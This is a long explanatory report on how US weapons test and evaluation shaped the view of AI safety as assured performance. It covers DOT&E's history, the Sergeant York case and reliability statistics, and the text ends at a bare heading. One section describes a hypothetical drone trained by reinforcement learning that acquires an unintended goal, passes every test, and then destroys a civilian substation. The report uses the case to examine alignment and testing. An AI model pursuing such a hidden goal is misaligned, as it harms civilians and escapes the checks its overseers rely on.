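# How weapons testing shaped the idea that safe AI is AI that performs as specified

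## What defence testing means by assurance, and what else AI safety can mean

The United States military uses test and evaluation to judge whether a weapon is ready for use. Engineers and soldiers operate the weapon, compare what it does with written requirements, and report the results to the officials who decide whether to buy and field it. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, developed this practice for aircraft, missiles and ships and now applies it to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). The practice treats a machine as safe when people have evidence that it will perform as specified in the conditions where they will use it. Many AI researchers use "safety" for a different concern, that a capable system may pursue a goal nobody intended.

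### A requirement and its tests

Suppose an army wants a small drone that can find and destroy vehicles carrying enemy air-defence radars. An operator launches it towards a search area. The drone then flies its own route, picks out a radar vehicle with its camera and radio receiver, and dives on it. The department would class the drone as an autonomous weapon system because it selects and attacks a target without further action by the operator.

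The army first has to write requirements, which are statements of what a system must do, precise enough for someone to check. One requirement might be that the drone finds and hits at least 80 percent of radar vehicles of five listed types within 40 minutes of launch, in a search area of 100 square kilometres, by day or night, even when satellite navigation is jammed. Another might allow at most one attack on anything else in 200 flights. These figures are invented, but the form is typical.

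The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises writers of requirements to use measurable goals, record the operating conditions they assume, and state what the system should do but not how. In theory, good requirements would let an outside firm build an acceptable drone and an outside test team work out how to check it. The department concedes that this often fails for autonomous behaviour. Plans for human crews can leave out a lot because people fill in the rest. A pilot would know to hold off when a radar truck has stopped beside a school bus, but the drone's designers need that instruction in writing, and they also need to know when the same attack would be right.

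Developmental testing takes place during design to find faults and check technical specifications, often on single components and early versions. A test might measure the distance at which the camera can distinguish a radar truck from a fuel truck, or how far the navigation drifts after ten minutes without a satellite signal. Parts that pass alone can still fail together, and according to the guidebook, a delay in one stage of the machine's decision cycle can become a serious problem further on. If the drone's tracking software runs half a second behind its camera, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour will be about seven metres from where the drone is aiming.

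Operational testing comes closer to war. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction to all the armed services, defines it as testing a system that represents the version to be produced or fielded, under realistic combat conditions and with typical military users. This wording follows the statute on operational testing. Testers might give the drone to an artillery unit with ordinary training, on a wet night, against an opposing force that switches its radars off, moves them and sets out decoys.

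The testers then judge two qualities. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which the unit equipped with the drone can carry out its missions. Because this definition concerns the unit, a drone that flies perfectly but sends its operators more alerts than they can handle can still count as ineffective. Operational suitability concerns whether soldiers can deploy the drone and keep it working, including whether it starts in the cold, whether spare batteries arrive, and how long a new operator takes to learn it. For many weapons, testers also assess how well the system survives attack and how much damage it does to its target.

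All these judgements hold for an intended environment. Besides terrain and weather, this includes the opposing forces a unit expects to meet and conditions that put the system under particular stress. The Department of Defense wants tests in settings that are "contested" by an enemy, "congested" by other military and civilian systems, and "constrained" by rules on the use of airspace or radio frequencies. Excellent results from a drone over an empty desert range are weak evidence of how it would perform in a valley full of farm vehicles and mobile-phone masts.

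All this work uses two checks, verification and validation. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it serves the need that led the army to ask for it. Suppose the specification calls for a cruising speed of 100 kilometres an hour and the drone reaches 110, so it passes verification. In a field exercise, however, the enemy crews pack up and leave ten minutes after switching on, and the drone needs fifteen to arrive. It fails validation because it is no use to the unit.

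"Validation" also has two narrower uses that cause confusion. Validating a computer simulation means checking that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. In machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples, developers use "validation data" to tune a model during training. A good score on this data does not show whether the finished drone is useful to a unit in the field.

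### From requirement to fielding

Testing is part of a larger process that the Pentagon calls acquisition, which runs from design and engineering through testing and deployment to upkeep and disposal (Schwartz, 2014, *Defense Acquisitions*). It begins with a military need and a requirement. Until recently, a joint body reviewed requirements from across the armed services. Under a November 2025 memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of War, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, each service determines its own requirements, and the joint body instead ranks the problems that the services share. Programme officials and testers draw up a test strategy, a contractor builds early versions, and developmental testing begins. For a major weapon, operational testing comes before the decision on full-rate production, and deployment and upkeep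 follow (Defense Acquisition University, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*). Urgent purchases and software follow different routes, and many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads an independent test office that Congress created in 1983, is responsible for overseeing selected programmes. In August 2026, Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was cutting that office and ending public reports on weapons testing.

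### Safety as assured performance

The officials who make these decisions rarely see the drone fly. They rely on assurance, which is confidence backed by reasons and evidence. One way to present the reasons is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, secure and fit for its purpose. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as "the drone attacks only listed radar vehicles inside its search area", and break it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One smaller claim might be that the drone never crosses the boundary of its area, supported by flight records and a mathematical check of the navigation code. Another might be that the software distinguishes radar trucks from other trucks.

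The writers must also look for "defeaters", the Department of Defense guidebook's term for facts that would undermine a claim. If every radar truck in the trials was painted the same green, the drone may have learned to recognise the paint rather than the truck. The writers must then address this, perhaps with new trials, or weaken the claim. They aim for "justified confidence" that the system will operate as intended in its operational environment.

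Behind this practice is the view that a system is safe when evidence shows, at a stated level of confidence, that it meets each requirement to a stated threshold in its intended environment. For the drone, one requirement is to hit listed radar vehicles, and the threshold is 80 percent. The environment is the search area, including darkness, jamming and the enemy. The level of confidence describes how strongly a limited number of test flights supports a claim about all later flights. Nine hits in ten trials exceeds the threshold, but a drone that hits only 70 percent of its targets in the long run would do at least that well in about 15 percent of ten-trial tests.

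This report calls the view that safe AI is AI that performs as specified "assured performance". That wording summarises a practice and has no official standing, but official wording comes close. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats testing, along with training and doctrine, as the source of "sufficient confidence" that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments".

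Inside the Department of Defense, "safety" often means something narrower than assured performance. The operational testing instruction lists it as one of fifteen considerations under suitability, alongside transportability and documentation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, describes system safety as minimising accidents, mistakes and misuse that could cause unnecessary harm. Assured performance covers everything in the requirements, including the drone's success against its proper targets.

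### Safety as the absence of unintended goals

The other meaning of AI safety starts from how learning systems acquire their behaviour. Programmers choose examples or a scoring rule instead of writing out the system's behaviour line by line, and a training procedure then adjusts the system until it scores well. Different internal objectives can produce the same good score, and the procedure cannot directly select the one the designers wanted. If the system acquires a different objective, that objective is called an unintended goal. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

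A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if its actions keep steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change, such as by taking another route when one is blocked. This doesn't imply that the system has feelings or desires. An unintended goal is more dangerous in a capable system, because the system can plan around obstacles that would usually stop a less capable one.

Defence testers and alignment researchers use the word "objective" differently. The Department of Defense manual defines AI as a machine-based system that works for "a given set of human-defined objectives". That is a reasonable starting point for a tester, because somebody did define the drone's task. An alignment researcher still has to find out whether the trained system pursues the objective people defined.

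### Three ways for the drone to go wrong

In a **malfunction**, the familiar case, the drone does not do what its makers built it to do. For example, dust covers the lens, the software mistakes a fuel tanker for a radar truck, and the drone attacks the tanker. The specification and the objective were sound, but the drone failed to meet them. Trials in dusty conditions would probably expose the fault, and engineers could respond with a better camera or more training images.

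With a **mistaken specification**, the drone does what the documents require, but the documents are wrong. Suppose the engineers defined a radar vehicle as any truck with a rotating antenna that transmits in a certain frequency band. The drone destroys a civilian weather service's truck that fits this definition, and verification finds no fault because the attack met the specification. Validation is more likely to reveal the mistake, provided that the exercise includes civilian vehicles that fit the definition.

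The guidebook gives a simpler example of the difficulty, in which a robot arm must grasp a tool and avoid everything else in its workspace. A requirement that the arm shall not contact objects would also forbid it to pick up the tool. Engineers could instead list the objects it must not contact, but no list can include everything that might turn up. Engineers who cannot find suitable wording sometimes drop the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer to guess what is intended.

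Illustrating an **unintended goal** requires a more capable drone, one whose software can predict the effects of different attacks. Its designers train it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and a scoring rule strengthens those that lead to reward. They reward hits on listed radar vehicles, which is what the army wants. But in the simulation every such hit also silences a radar, and nothing else the drone can attack has that effect. Training could therefore produce a drone that steers towards destroying the vehicles or one that steers towards silencing the radars, and both would score the same. Suppose it produces the second. On the test range each radar runs off a generator on its own truck, so the drone hits the trucks and passes every trial. In the war, three radars draw power from a substation that also supplies a town. The drone correctly identifies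 the substation, flies an excellent route to it and destroys it.

One could fairly call this another malfunction, since the drone struck something outside its list and a tester who saw it would record a failure whatever the cause. But the right repair depends on the cause. A better camera would change nothing, because the drone made no error of recognition, and better planning software would help it find more substations. Rewriting the requirement would not help either, because it already limited attacks to radar vehicles. The designers would have to change the training. To discover this, they would want a trial in which destroying the truck and silencing the radar called for different actions, and somebody would have to suspect the difference before setting one up. Records of the drone's internal decisions might also reveal the problem, and the guidebook recommends building in instruments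 to collect them.

Parts of the official guidance come close to addressing this case. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that decision-making components may be black boxes or rest on "deeply buried, undocumented optimization criteria", though its concern there is that such components will interact unpredictably with one another. The manual on AI-enabled systems tells testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks and to describe any behaviour that emerges without explicit programming. Testers would have seen neither from the drone on the range with the generators. The manual would not have governed the drone's testing anyway, because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

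## How independent weapons testing was built, 1960s to 1990s

The rules that would govern tests of the radar-hunting drone developed over about thirty years, as Pentagon officials and members of Congress grew less willing to trust developers' claims about their own products.

### A second firm checks the code

In independent verification and validation, one organisation writes a program, and another checks it and reports to the customer. The practice is usually traced to the ballistic missile programmes of the 1960s, in which the Air Force hired separate contractors to check guidance and targeting software. The Air Force could not test the software by launching a nuclear missile at its real target. The programmers were also not the best people to look for their own mistakes, because someone who has misread a requirement will probably write a test with the same misreading. A second firm can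 go back to the requirement, work out for itself what the program should produce, and compare that with the program's actual output.

The missile programmes provided other reasons for independent checks. To field missiles quickly, General Bernard Schriever's Air Force organisation developed and produced them at the same time, a method called concurrency. It delivered a family of missiles and space vehicles but bypassed some of the usual checks, and a series of flight-test failures and cost overruns followed.

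Developers still did much of the checking themselves. In 1972 the Air Force commissioned Autonetics' *Software Validation Study* of the ground and flight programs for the Minuteman III missile. An Autonetics employee spent six months going through the files of the company's own engineers and interviewing them. This was a reasonable way to learn how the programs were developed, but it gave the Air Force the developer's account. Two years later the Defense Science Board (1974), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called for orderly and systematic testing of software.

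NIST, the federal standards agency, later advised that verification and validation bring the most benefit when people outside the development team do the work. In *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a National Research Council committee found numerous definitions of the term in use across industry, and complained that new terms coined by NASA had made the committee's discussions harder.

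### The 1970 case against testing by the developer

In July 1969 President Nixon and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, appointed a panel to study how the Department of Defense was organised. Hoping for a fresh look, they chose mostly members who did not know the department, and gave them a year. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) covered subjects from procurement to telecommunications, including a few pages on operational testing.

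The panel distinguished this from "functional" testing, in which engineers check a weapon against the technical specifications in its contract, much as in today's developmental testing. It found little wrong with functional testing. Operational tests, however, often produced no data useful for deciding what to buy. Some never took place, and others were so poorly designed or controlled that nobody could use them to compare weapons. No office above the individual services was in charge of operational testing as a whole. The Pentagon had set up a small directorate for operational testing in 1966, but had put it inside the research and engineering office, where it had little influence.

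Each service had its own arrangements for operational testing. In the Army, the panel wrote, "the developer, in effect, tests and evaluates the operational suitability of what he develops." The Air Force left operational testing largely to the commands that would fly the aircraft, which lacked the staff and facilities to do it well. The Navy had an independent test force that reported directly to the service's chief, but the panel was still not satisfied, because the Navy relied on the judgement of experienced officers and collected few hard measurements.

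The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) makes the fullest argument for independence, though the panel printed it without necessarily endorsing it. The Army's testers worked under the developer. Army officials had defended this as an administrative convenience and said the testers' integrity kept them objective, and high-level reviews in 1966 and 1969 had left this arrangement unchanged. The staff objected, without accusing the testers of dishonesty, that bad news about a weapon had to pass through the organisation responsible for it before reaching the Army's leaders.

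The staff's example was the Air Force's Air Proving Ground Command in Florida, which had tested aircraft and weapons for years and reported directly to the chief of staff. The command grew large, expensive and slow to respond, and in a budget squeeze in 1957 the Air Force shrank it and placed it under the organization that developed the weapons. According to the staff, it soon could no longer do effective operational testing, and some of the service's early troubles in Vietnam followed from tests it had failed to run. The example suggests that independence mattered, but the command lost its funding at the same time, so it is hard to know which loss did the damage. The staff also noted that the Navy's test force, with about 1,400 people, had survived partly by keeping its costs low.

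The panel recommended an assistant secretary for test and evaluation, a separate budget category, and a Defense Test Agency to review test designs and monitor or perform tests. Its staff proposed a group of 30 to 40 professionals under a civilian head, reporting to the deputy secretary. The staff doubted that operational tests of a major weapon could finish in time to settle whether to start producing it, unless the department changed how it bought weapons.

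### A director who reports to Congress

Some changes followed quickly. In 1971, Congress required the Defense Department to report operational test results to it, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The deputy secretary told the services to assign the tests to commands independent of the developers and the eventual users.

However, the services still judged their own weapons, and Congress depended on what they chose to report. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), testified in June 1983 about data sheets that left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses (*Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*). It also feared that officials gave test results too little weight when a programme had national priority or influential supporters. GAO backed a bill to create an independent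 director.

That September the proposal became law as part of Congress' *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1984* (1983). It created DOT&E, the office that the Pentagon has recently moved to cut. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces, now sets out the director's position. The president appoints a civilian, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take a view directly to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval. The department may not make the director responsible for developmental testing, beyond offering advice, so the office does not have to judge a design that it helped to develop.

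The Pentagon's definition of operational testing comes from the same statute, which calls for a field test of the weapon or a key component under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, an assessment of a major weapon based only on computer modelling, simulation or a reading of the design documents does not count as the required field test.

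After the tests, the director gives separate opinions on whether they were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Both opinions are necessary because a poor weapon can do well in an easy test. The secretary, other senior officials and the congressional defence committees all receive the same report, and the secretary may attach comments but may not edit it. *10 USC 139* also requires the director to answer requests from Congress and gives operational testing a separate line in the budget.

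Before the report is ready, the department can build a limited number of weapons, which it calls low-rate initial production. It cannot make a final decision to go further until the committees have the report. The rule doesn't require the report to be favourable, so a secretary could still order hundreds more of a weapon the report found ineffective, but the members of Congress who vote on the money would have the same report.

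Section 4171 also limits the manufacturer's role in testing. Its employees may not help conduct the operational test, except in jobs that the department plans for them to do in war, such as maintenance. A contractor that has helped develop or build the weapon may not take part in setting the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The director may not hire such a contractor for advice without a written waiver, which the department's inspector general then reviews. The section dates from 1989, six years after the act that created the office. In 1992 Congress exempted contractors from the rule on setting criteria if their only earlier work on the weapon had been testing it for the federal government.

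### The Sergeant York gun

The new office soon disagreed with the Army over the Sergeant York, or DIVAD, an air-defence gun. The Army wanted it to protect troops near the front line from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. Each vehicle had a crew of three and carried two 40-millimetre guns on the chassis of an older tank. Radar aimed the guns and a computer controlled them. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives the planned purchase as 614 vehicles for $4.04 billion.

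The Army began the programme in February 1977 and planned to have the gun in service by October 1983. As in the missile programmes, production would start before development had finished. Two firms competed to design the gun, and the Army supervised them little beyond a two-day review each quarter. It set 12 firm requirements and listed 43 others that the firms could trade away to save money. Ford Aerospace gave up night vision. Officials expected few surprises because the main parts were already proven, and they left much of the testing, including cold-climate and electromagnetic interference tests, until after production had begun.

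The parts were hard to combine. Both firms' prototypes were so immature when they arrived in 1980 that the Army cancelled a 30-day demonstration. After further tests it chose Ford, and in May 1981 it signed a contract with options to buy three batches at fixed prices. Each option came due on a set date, regardless of the gun's test results.

GAO, Congress's auditor, continued its warnings in *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982), which said that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential, although a production decision was due. The Army ordered the first batch that May. It also abandoned a planned reliability test when its test agencies found the prototype unfit for testing. Ford and the Army's project manager then directed some reliability tests together. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) described this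 as a departure from normal procedure. The Army and Ford were still dividing the work in September 1984, when GAO reported that Army testers were checking how the gun handled electronic countermeasures and told friend from foe, while Ford assessed its own tests against 26 contract specifications.

By then the Army had bought 146 guns. A short operational test in the summer of 1984 was too small and unrealistic to be conclusive. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put off further purchases until the Army had run a fuller test. According to Time, Congress would release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met the performance specifications in its contract.

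The Army first measured the gun against those specifications between December 1984 and May 1985. The gun met 141 of the 163 tested, or about 87 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the misses particularly significant. The subsystem that powered and moved the gun ran 36 hours between failures instead of the specified 260.

The operational test ran from April to June 1985. In simulated 30-minute battles, aircraft attacked a force protected by either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun. The Army had decided beforehand that the Sergeant York would count as effective if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36 percent compared with the Vulcan. The testers got 51 valid trials, and evaluators disagreed about how to interpret them.

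The Army's experimentation centre thought that 51 trials were too few and too different from one another. It gave more weight to the gun's more than 1,200 individual chances to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun had been ineffective. The Army's operational test agency went back to the trials. It dropped those in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat to the force, which left an even smaller sample, and concluded that the gun had met the criterion. The agency also found that the gun was ready for use at most 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent. It estimated 33 percent when it included waits for logistics support and administrative delays.

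On August 22 the Army took the official position that the Sergeant York was significantly better than the Vulcan, though some faults remained. GAO reported that the Army's evaluations had become more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy. The Department of Defense later objected that the experimentation centre had offered only a quick first look, before a detailed analysis of all the trials was available. That may explain some of the difference within the Army, but DOT&E's evaluators reviewed the same data and still disagreed with the Army's final view. They accepted that the gun improved on the Vulcan, but found that it had not adequately protected the force and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. Helicopters had hovered beyond its range and fired at the troops it was defending. Part of the dispute was therefore about the standard, since the Army had compared the gun with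 a weak predecessor while DOT&E had judged whether it could do the job.

Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the DIVAD programme on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* put spending at $1.8 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reported Weinberger as saying that cancellation would save $3 billion.

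The department pointed out that the hovering helicopters had stayed beyond the range the gun was designed for. This is a fair defence of the designers, but it also shows the difference between verification and validation, because Ford could have met every specification and still delivered a gun that did not protect the troops. Under its warranty, Ford had to correct failures to meet the contract specifications in controlled tests, but owed the Army nothing if the gun failed in the operational test. Even Congress's condition on the funding referred to the contract. For a later air-defence weapon, the subject of GAO's *Air Defense Antitank System*, Congress instead barred further procurement spending until the weapon met the Army's operational test requirements. The weapon proved unreliable, and in August 1990 the Army postponed production for two years.

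### Firing at the Bradley

A dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, was about what happens when the vehicle is hit. James Burton, an Air Force officer working in the Pentagon, pressed for tests in which gunners would fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys carrying fuel and ammunition. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) credits his tests with forcing the Army to improve the vehicle's armour and fire protection. It also claims that the changes saved lives, but POGO is an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher testing, so it is not a neutral source.

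Congress responded with a live-fire law. In the text reprinted by the National Academies, its main requirements applied to decisions on full production made after May 1987. Under the current version, in the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs*, the department must complete realistic survivability tests and submit a report on them before a covered system can go beyond low-rate production. By the time the law passed, weapons testing had already drawn wider public attention. The Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management's *A Formula for Action* (1986) listed "test deficiencies" with overpriced spare parts among the "horror stories" that had shaken confidence in defence buying.

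### Whom the testers distrusted

These episodes taught testers to be wary of the people who build a weapon or want to buy it. A programme could go wrong without anyone lying. In GAO's account of the Sergeant York, a few Army officials watched the early work, outsiders saw little of it, and the fixed prices gave everyone a reason to keep to the schedule. This led to "unwarranted optimism" about faults that the tests had already exposed.

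A weapon's manufacturer was not always its keenest supporter. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Ford had expected to lose more than $200 million on the gun, and quoted a retired general who thought the company had done little to save it. The Army wanted the gun too, so keeping only the contractor away from the tests would have left much of the problem unsolved. The director's independence from the department's own buyers therefore matters as much as the limits on contractors.

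Even independent testers learn little from an easy test, so the reformers also asked for realism. They wanted ordinary soldiers to operate the weapons, an opponent who fought back, and live ammunition fired at equipment whose ability to survive combat was in doubt.

Nobody suspected that a weapon would change its behavior to influence a test. A worn turret motor fails whether or not an evaluator is watching, and the Sergeant York's computer had no way to perform better for the Army than for DOT&E. If testers kept people with a stake in the weapon away from the results and made the conditions hard enough, they could expect it to perform roughly as well in battle as it had in the tests.

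### The argument over delay

Programme managers have long complained that operational testing costs money and delays weapons that soldiers need. They also object that testing an early model can discredit it for faults that engineers are already fixing. The Sergeant York gave this second objection some support. Officials said at the time that the abandoned reliability test used a prototype that had nearly worn-out parts and lacked features planned for the production model.

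The Multiple Launch Rocket System, another Army weapon of the period, suggests that a fast programme can work. It followed a similar strategy and reached the troops in just over six years, though it entered full production with some reliability and accuracy problems. GAO attributed this result to the weapon being much simpler, with no radar and no need to follow moving targets. Unlike the original Sergeant York plan, its schedule also left room for an operational test of production models before the decision on full production.

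Testing less did not save the Sergeant York much time either. The Army had so little test data that it struggled to justify its budget requests, which contributed to a funding cut that delayed the production decision by 18 months. The Army still expected to field the gun about ten years after the programme began. Seven conventional programmes in GAO's comparison averaged nearly twelve years, and the Patriot air-defence missile took almost sixteen.

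The complaint led to several attempts to rein in the office. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1995), a senator who had helped write the 1983 law warned that a committee of both houses was considering abolishing the office. Two decades later, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again*, the House passed a bill requiring DOT&E to ensure that testing did not unnecessarily delay programmes or raise their costs.

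Congress also asked its auditors at GAO to check the complaint, and GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) gives the best evidence on it. DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Military officials told GAO that 42 of them, about 9 percent, had disputes with the office serious enough to affect cost or schedule. GAO examined a sample of the disputed programmes and found significant effects in only a few cases. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that many of the disputes ended in DOT&E's favour, and some service officials said that resolving them had helped them manage their requirements.

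The services supplied the figure of 42 and had every reason to mention their grievances, so it probably omits few serious disputes. But GAO was counting disputes, so the audit's 9 percent does not measure the time and equipment that testing takes. Even a test that everyone agrees to run takes months and uses up aircraft, ships and ammunition.

DOT&E (2014) did its own study of why programmes ran late. It found "programmatic" problems in 26 of 35 Army programmes and problems conducting tests in 16 of 43 Navy programmes, many of them because the necessary ships or targets, or the system itself, were not available. An office defending its own work deserves the same suspicion as a developer, but the Navy figure is awkward for testers to publish because it means that running a test can cause delay.

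On immature designs, the testers reply that a developer's assurance that a fault is under control must itself be tested. DOT&E described operational tests that uncovered faults programme offices thought they had fixed, or showed that a workaround was useless in practice. One case involved a crane on a class of small Navy warships. After testers first saw problems with the crane, the programme office worked with the supplier to improve it. Breakdowns still reduced its availability, and the crew had limited ability to diagnose or repair them. Without the crane, the ship could not launch its boats or the underwater vehicle it needed to find mines.

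## How a set of trials becomes a claim about reliability

After a few dozen trials, testers have to tell officials how a weapon will perform over thousands of later uses, so they use statistics to make the estimate. They usually want to estimate reliability, which the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) defines as the probability that a system performs its intended function, under appropriate operating conditions, for a specified period.

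### Trials without a failure

The arithmetic is simplest when every trial succeeds. Suppose the army wants evidence that its radar-hunting drone works on at least 90 percent of flights, and counts each flight as a success or a failure. The reliability it wants to show, R, is then 0.9. If the drone's true reliability were exactly R, and no flight affected another, the chance of n successes in a row would be Rⁿ. A less reliable drone would have a lower chance.

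A long run of successes is therefore hard to explain unless the drone is better than R. Testers decide how long the run must be by choosing a confidence level, C. They ask for enough flights that a drone no better than R would get through them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trials is

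n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. Quality engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of their commonest grounds for choosing a sample size.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | ln(1 − C) / ln(R) | Trials, all successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 15.3 | 16 |
| 99% | 95% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of trials needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate, so a tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many trials. The drone's other requirement, at most one attack on a wrong target in 200 flights, means 99.5 percent reliability. To show that even at 80 percent confidence, the army would need 322 flights without a wrong attack.

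The 80 percent confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the drone is good. A drone with a true reliability of 90 percent or less would pass all 16 flights at most 19 percent of the time, so an army that ran this test on many inadequate designs would still accept some of them.

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* defines "consumer risk" as the chance of accepting a system that falls below the required reliability. The contractor worries more about "producer risk", the chance that testers reject a good system. In the 16-flight test, a drone with a true reliability of 95 percent, well above the requirement, has only a 44 percent chance of passing. The National Research Council panel worked through a similar case. Eight successes in eight trials support a claim of 81 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence, but a system needs a true reliability of 97.1 percent to have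 a 79 percent chance of succeeding in all eight.

Allowing some failures helps the contractor but lengthens the test. If the army allows one failure, it needs 29 flights to make the same claim about the drone, and a drone that is 95 percent reliable passes 57 percent of the time. In a DOT&E example that holds consumer risk at 10 percent, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and leaves a producer risk of 58 percent. A test that allows five failures takes 18,550 miles and still leaves a producer risk of 32 percent. According to SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, reducing both risks to zero would take an infinitely long test.

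Testers can save time by counting earlier evidence. In the same DOT&E example, a Bayesian method, which combines new results with what was already known, needs 2,940 miles for the one-failure test and reduces producer risk to 5 percent. The saving depends on the earlier data being relevant. DOT&E warns against simply averaging pooled results from different tests, because the conditions may have differed.

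For equipment that runs for hours at a time, testers usually count failures per hour. DOT&E's example is a howitzer that must have a 75 percent chance of completing an 18-hour mission. If the chance of a failure in the next hour never changes, the chance of lasting t hours is e^(−t/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. To meet the requirement, the howitzer must then average 62.5 hours between failures.

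The assumption that equipment fails at a constant rate is often doubtful, because mechanical parts wear out and some electronics fail early from manufacturing defects. The National Research Council panel found that military testers used the constant-rate model far more than any other. Its example was a test to distinguish a component that lasts 1,000 hours on average from one that lasts 500. Under the constant-rate model, the test takes up to 10,305 hours, but if testers know that the part wears out in a particular way, 2,980 hours is enough. Here the wrong model only wastes money, but the panel warned that in other cases it could mislead people about how reliable the equipment is.

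### Choosing the conditions

These calculations treat the trials as a sample of how a weapon will be used in service, so somebody has to define that use in a mission profile, which describes the tasks the weapon will perform and the conditions it will face. The drone's profile might assume that 70 percent of flights are by day with working satellite navigation and 30 percent are at night under jamming.

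Testers often report an average across conditions, weighted by how common and how important each one is. Suppose the drone hits 95 percent of its targets by day and 50 percent at night under jamming, and the two conditions are weighted 70 and 30 percent. Its weighted average of 81.5 percent meets the army's 80 percent requirement, but a unit that fights mostly at night under jamming will miss nearly half its targets. The panel noted that testers very much want to know how a weapon performs in each condition. The department usually can't make this a formal aim, because it would take too many trials.

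Testers may have more conditions to cover than trials to run. Henry Dubin, the technical director of the Army's operational test command, challenged the panel to find a way to learn about many scenarios from tests in only a few. Designed experiments, in which testers plan how to vary several factors together, partly solve this problem.

Suppose the army has eight flights to study the effects of darkness, jamming and decoys. It could make two flights by day with no jamming or decoys, and two more for each factor, changing only that factor. It would then measure each effect by comparing two flights with two others. Alternatively, it could fly each of the eight possible combinations once. Four flights would be at night and four by day, with jamming and decoys spread evenly across both groups, so the army could compare four flights with four others for every factor. Changing one factor at a time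 would take 16 flights to give the same precision.

The combined plan can also expose faults that appear only when conditions coincide. A drone might navigate by camera when an enemy jams its satellite signal, and by satellite when it is too dark for the camera, but get lost when the signal is jammed in the dark. Changing one factor at a time would never test both conditions together. A single lost drone could still be bad luck, so testers would want to repeat the flight.

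To learn more from each trial, testers must assume more. In a hypothetical example from the panel, they fire a missile twice at each of four ranges, once with smoke or other obscurants and once without. If they assume that the effects of range and obscurants add together, the variance of their estimate for each condition falls by more than a third. If they also assume that miss distance increases linearly with range, the variance falls by more than half. But a false assumption will bias the estimates.

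### How the Pentagon took up designed experiments

The panel examined plans for several real tests, including one of the Longbow Apache attack helicopter. It found many good uses of particular techniques but no evidence of a methodical approach to planning. It also concluded that testers of most complicated systems could not afford enough trials to reach the usual levels of statistical confidence. The Longbow planners wanted to detect a 10-point improvement in hit rate over the older Apache, with a 10 percent risk of finding an improvement that didn't exist and a 10 percent risk of missing one that did. They needed about 325 chances to fire for each type of helicopter.

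The National Research Council panel's main proposal was that Congress amend the law to change the purpose of operational testing. Testers would try to learn about a weapon throughout its development, starting with small, cheap trials, instead of mainly confirming at the end that it met its requirements.

About a decade later, the test agencies took up the panel's advice on experimental design. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments (DOE) in Test and Evaluation* (2009) records that they endorsed the method after a meeting that February. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), the director told the services that test plans should measure mission success, identify the factors that affect it, and vary those factors systematically. The plans should also include statistical measures to help officials decide how much testing was enough.

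In *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), the director of DOT&E wrote that all the test agencies had adopted design of experiments to some degree, but complained that the Navy's test force was not following its intent. The method has lasted, and a Department of Defense guidebook on simulation (2025) has a chapter on it.

Even a well-designed plan has to limit live firings. A sample plan for a guided weapon in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* collects its main data from 60 runs in which the weapon stays attached to the aircraft. The aircraft releases the weapon in only four other runs.

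### From failure rates to acceptable risk

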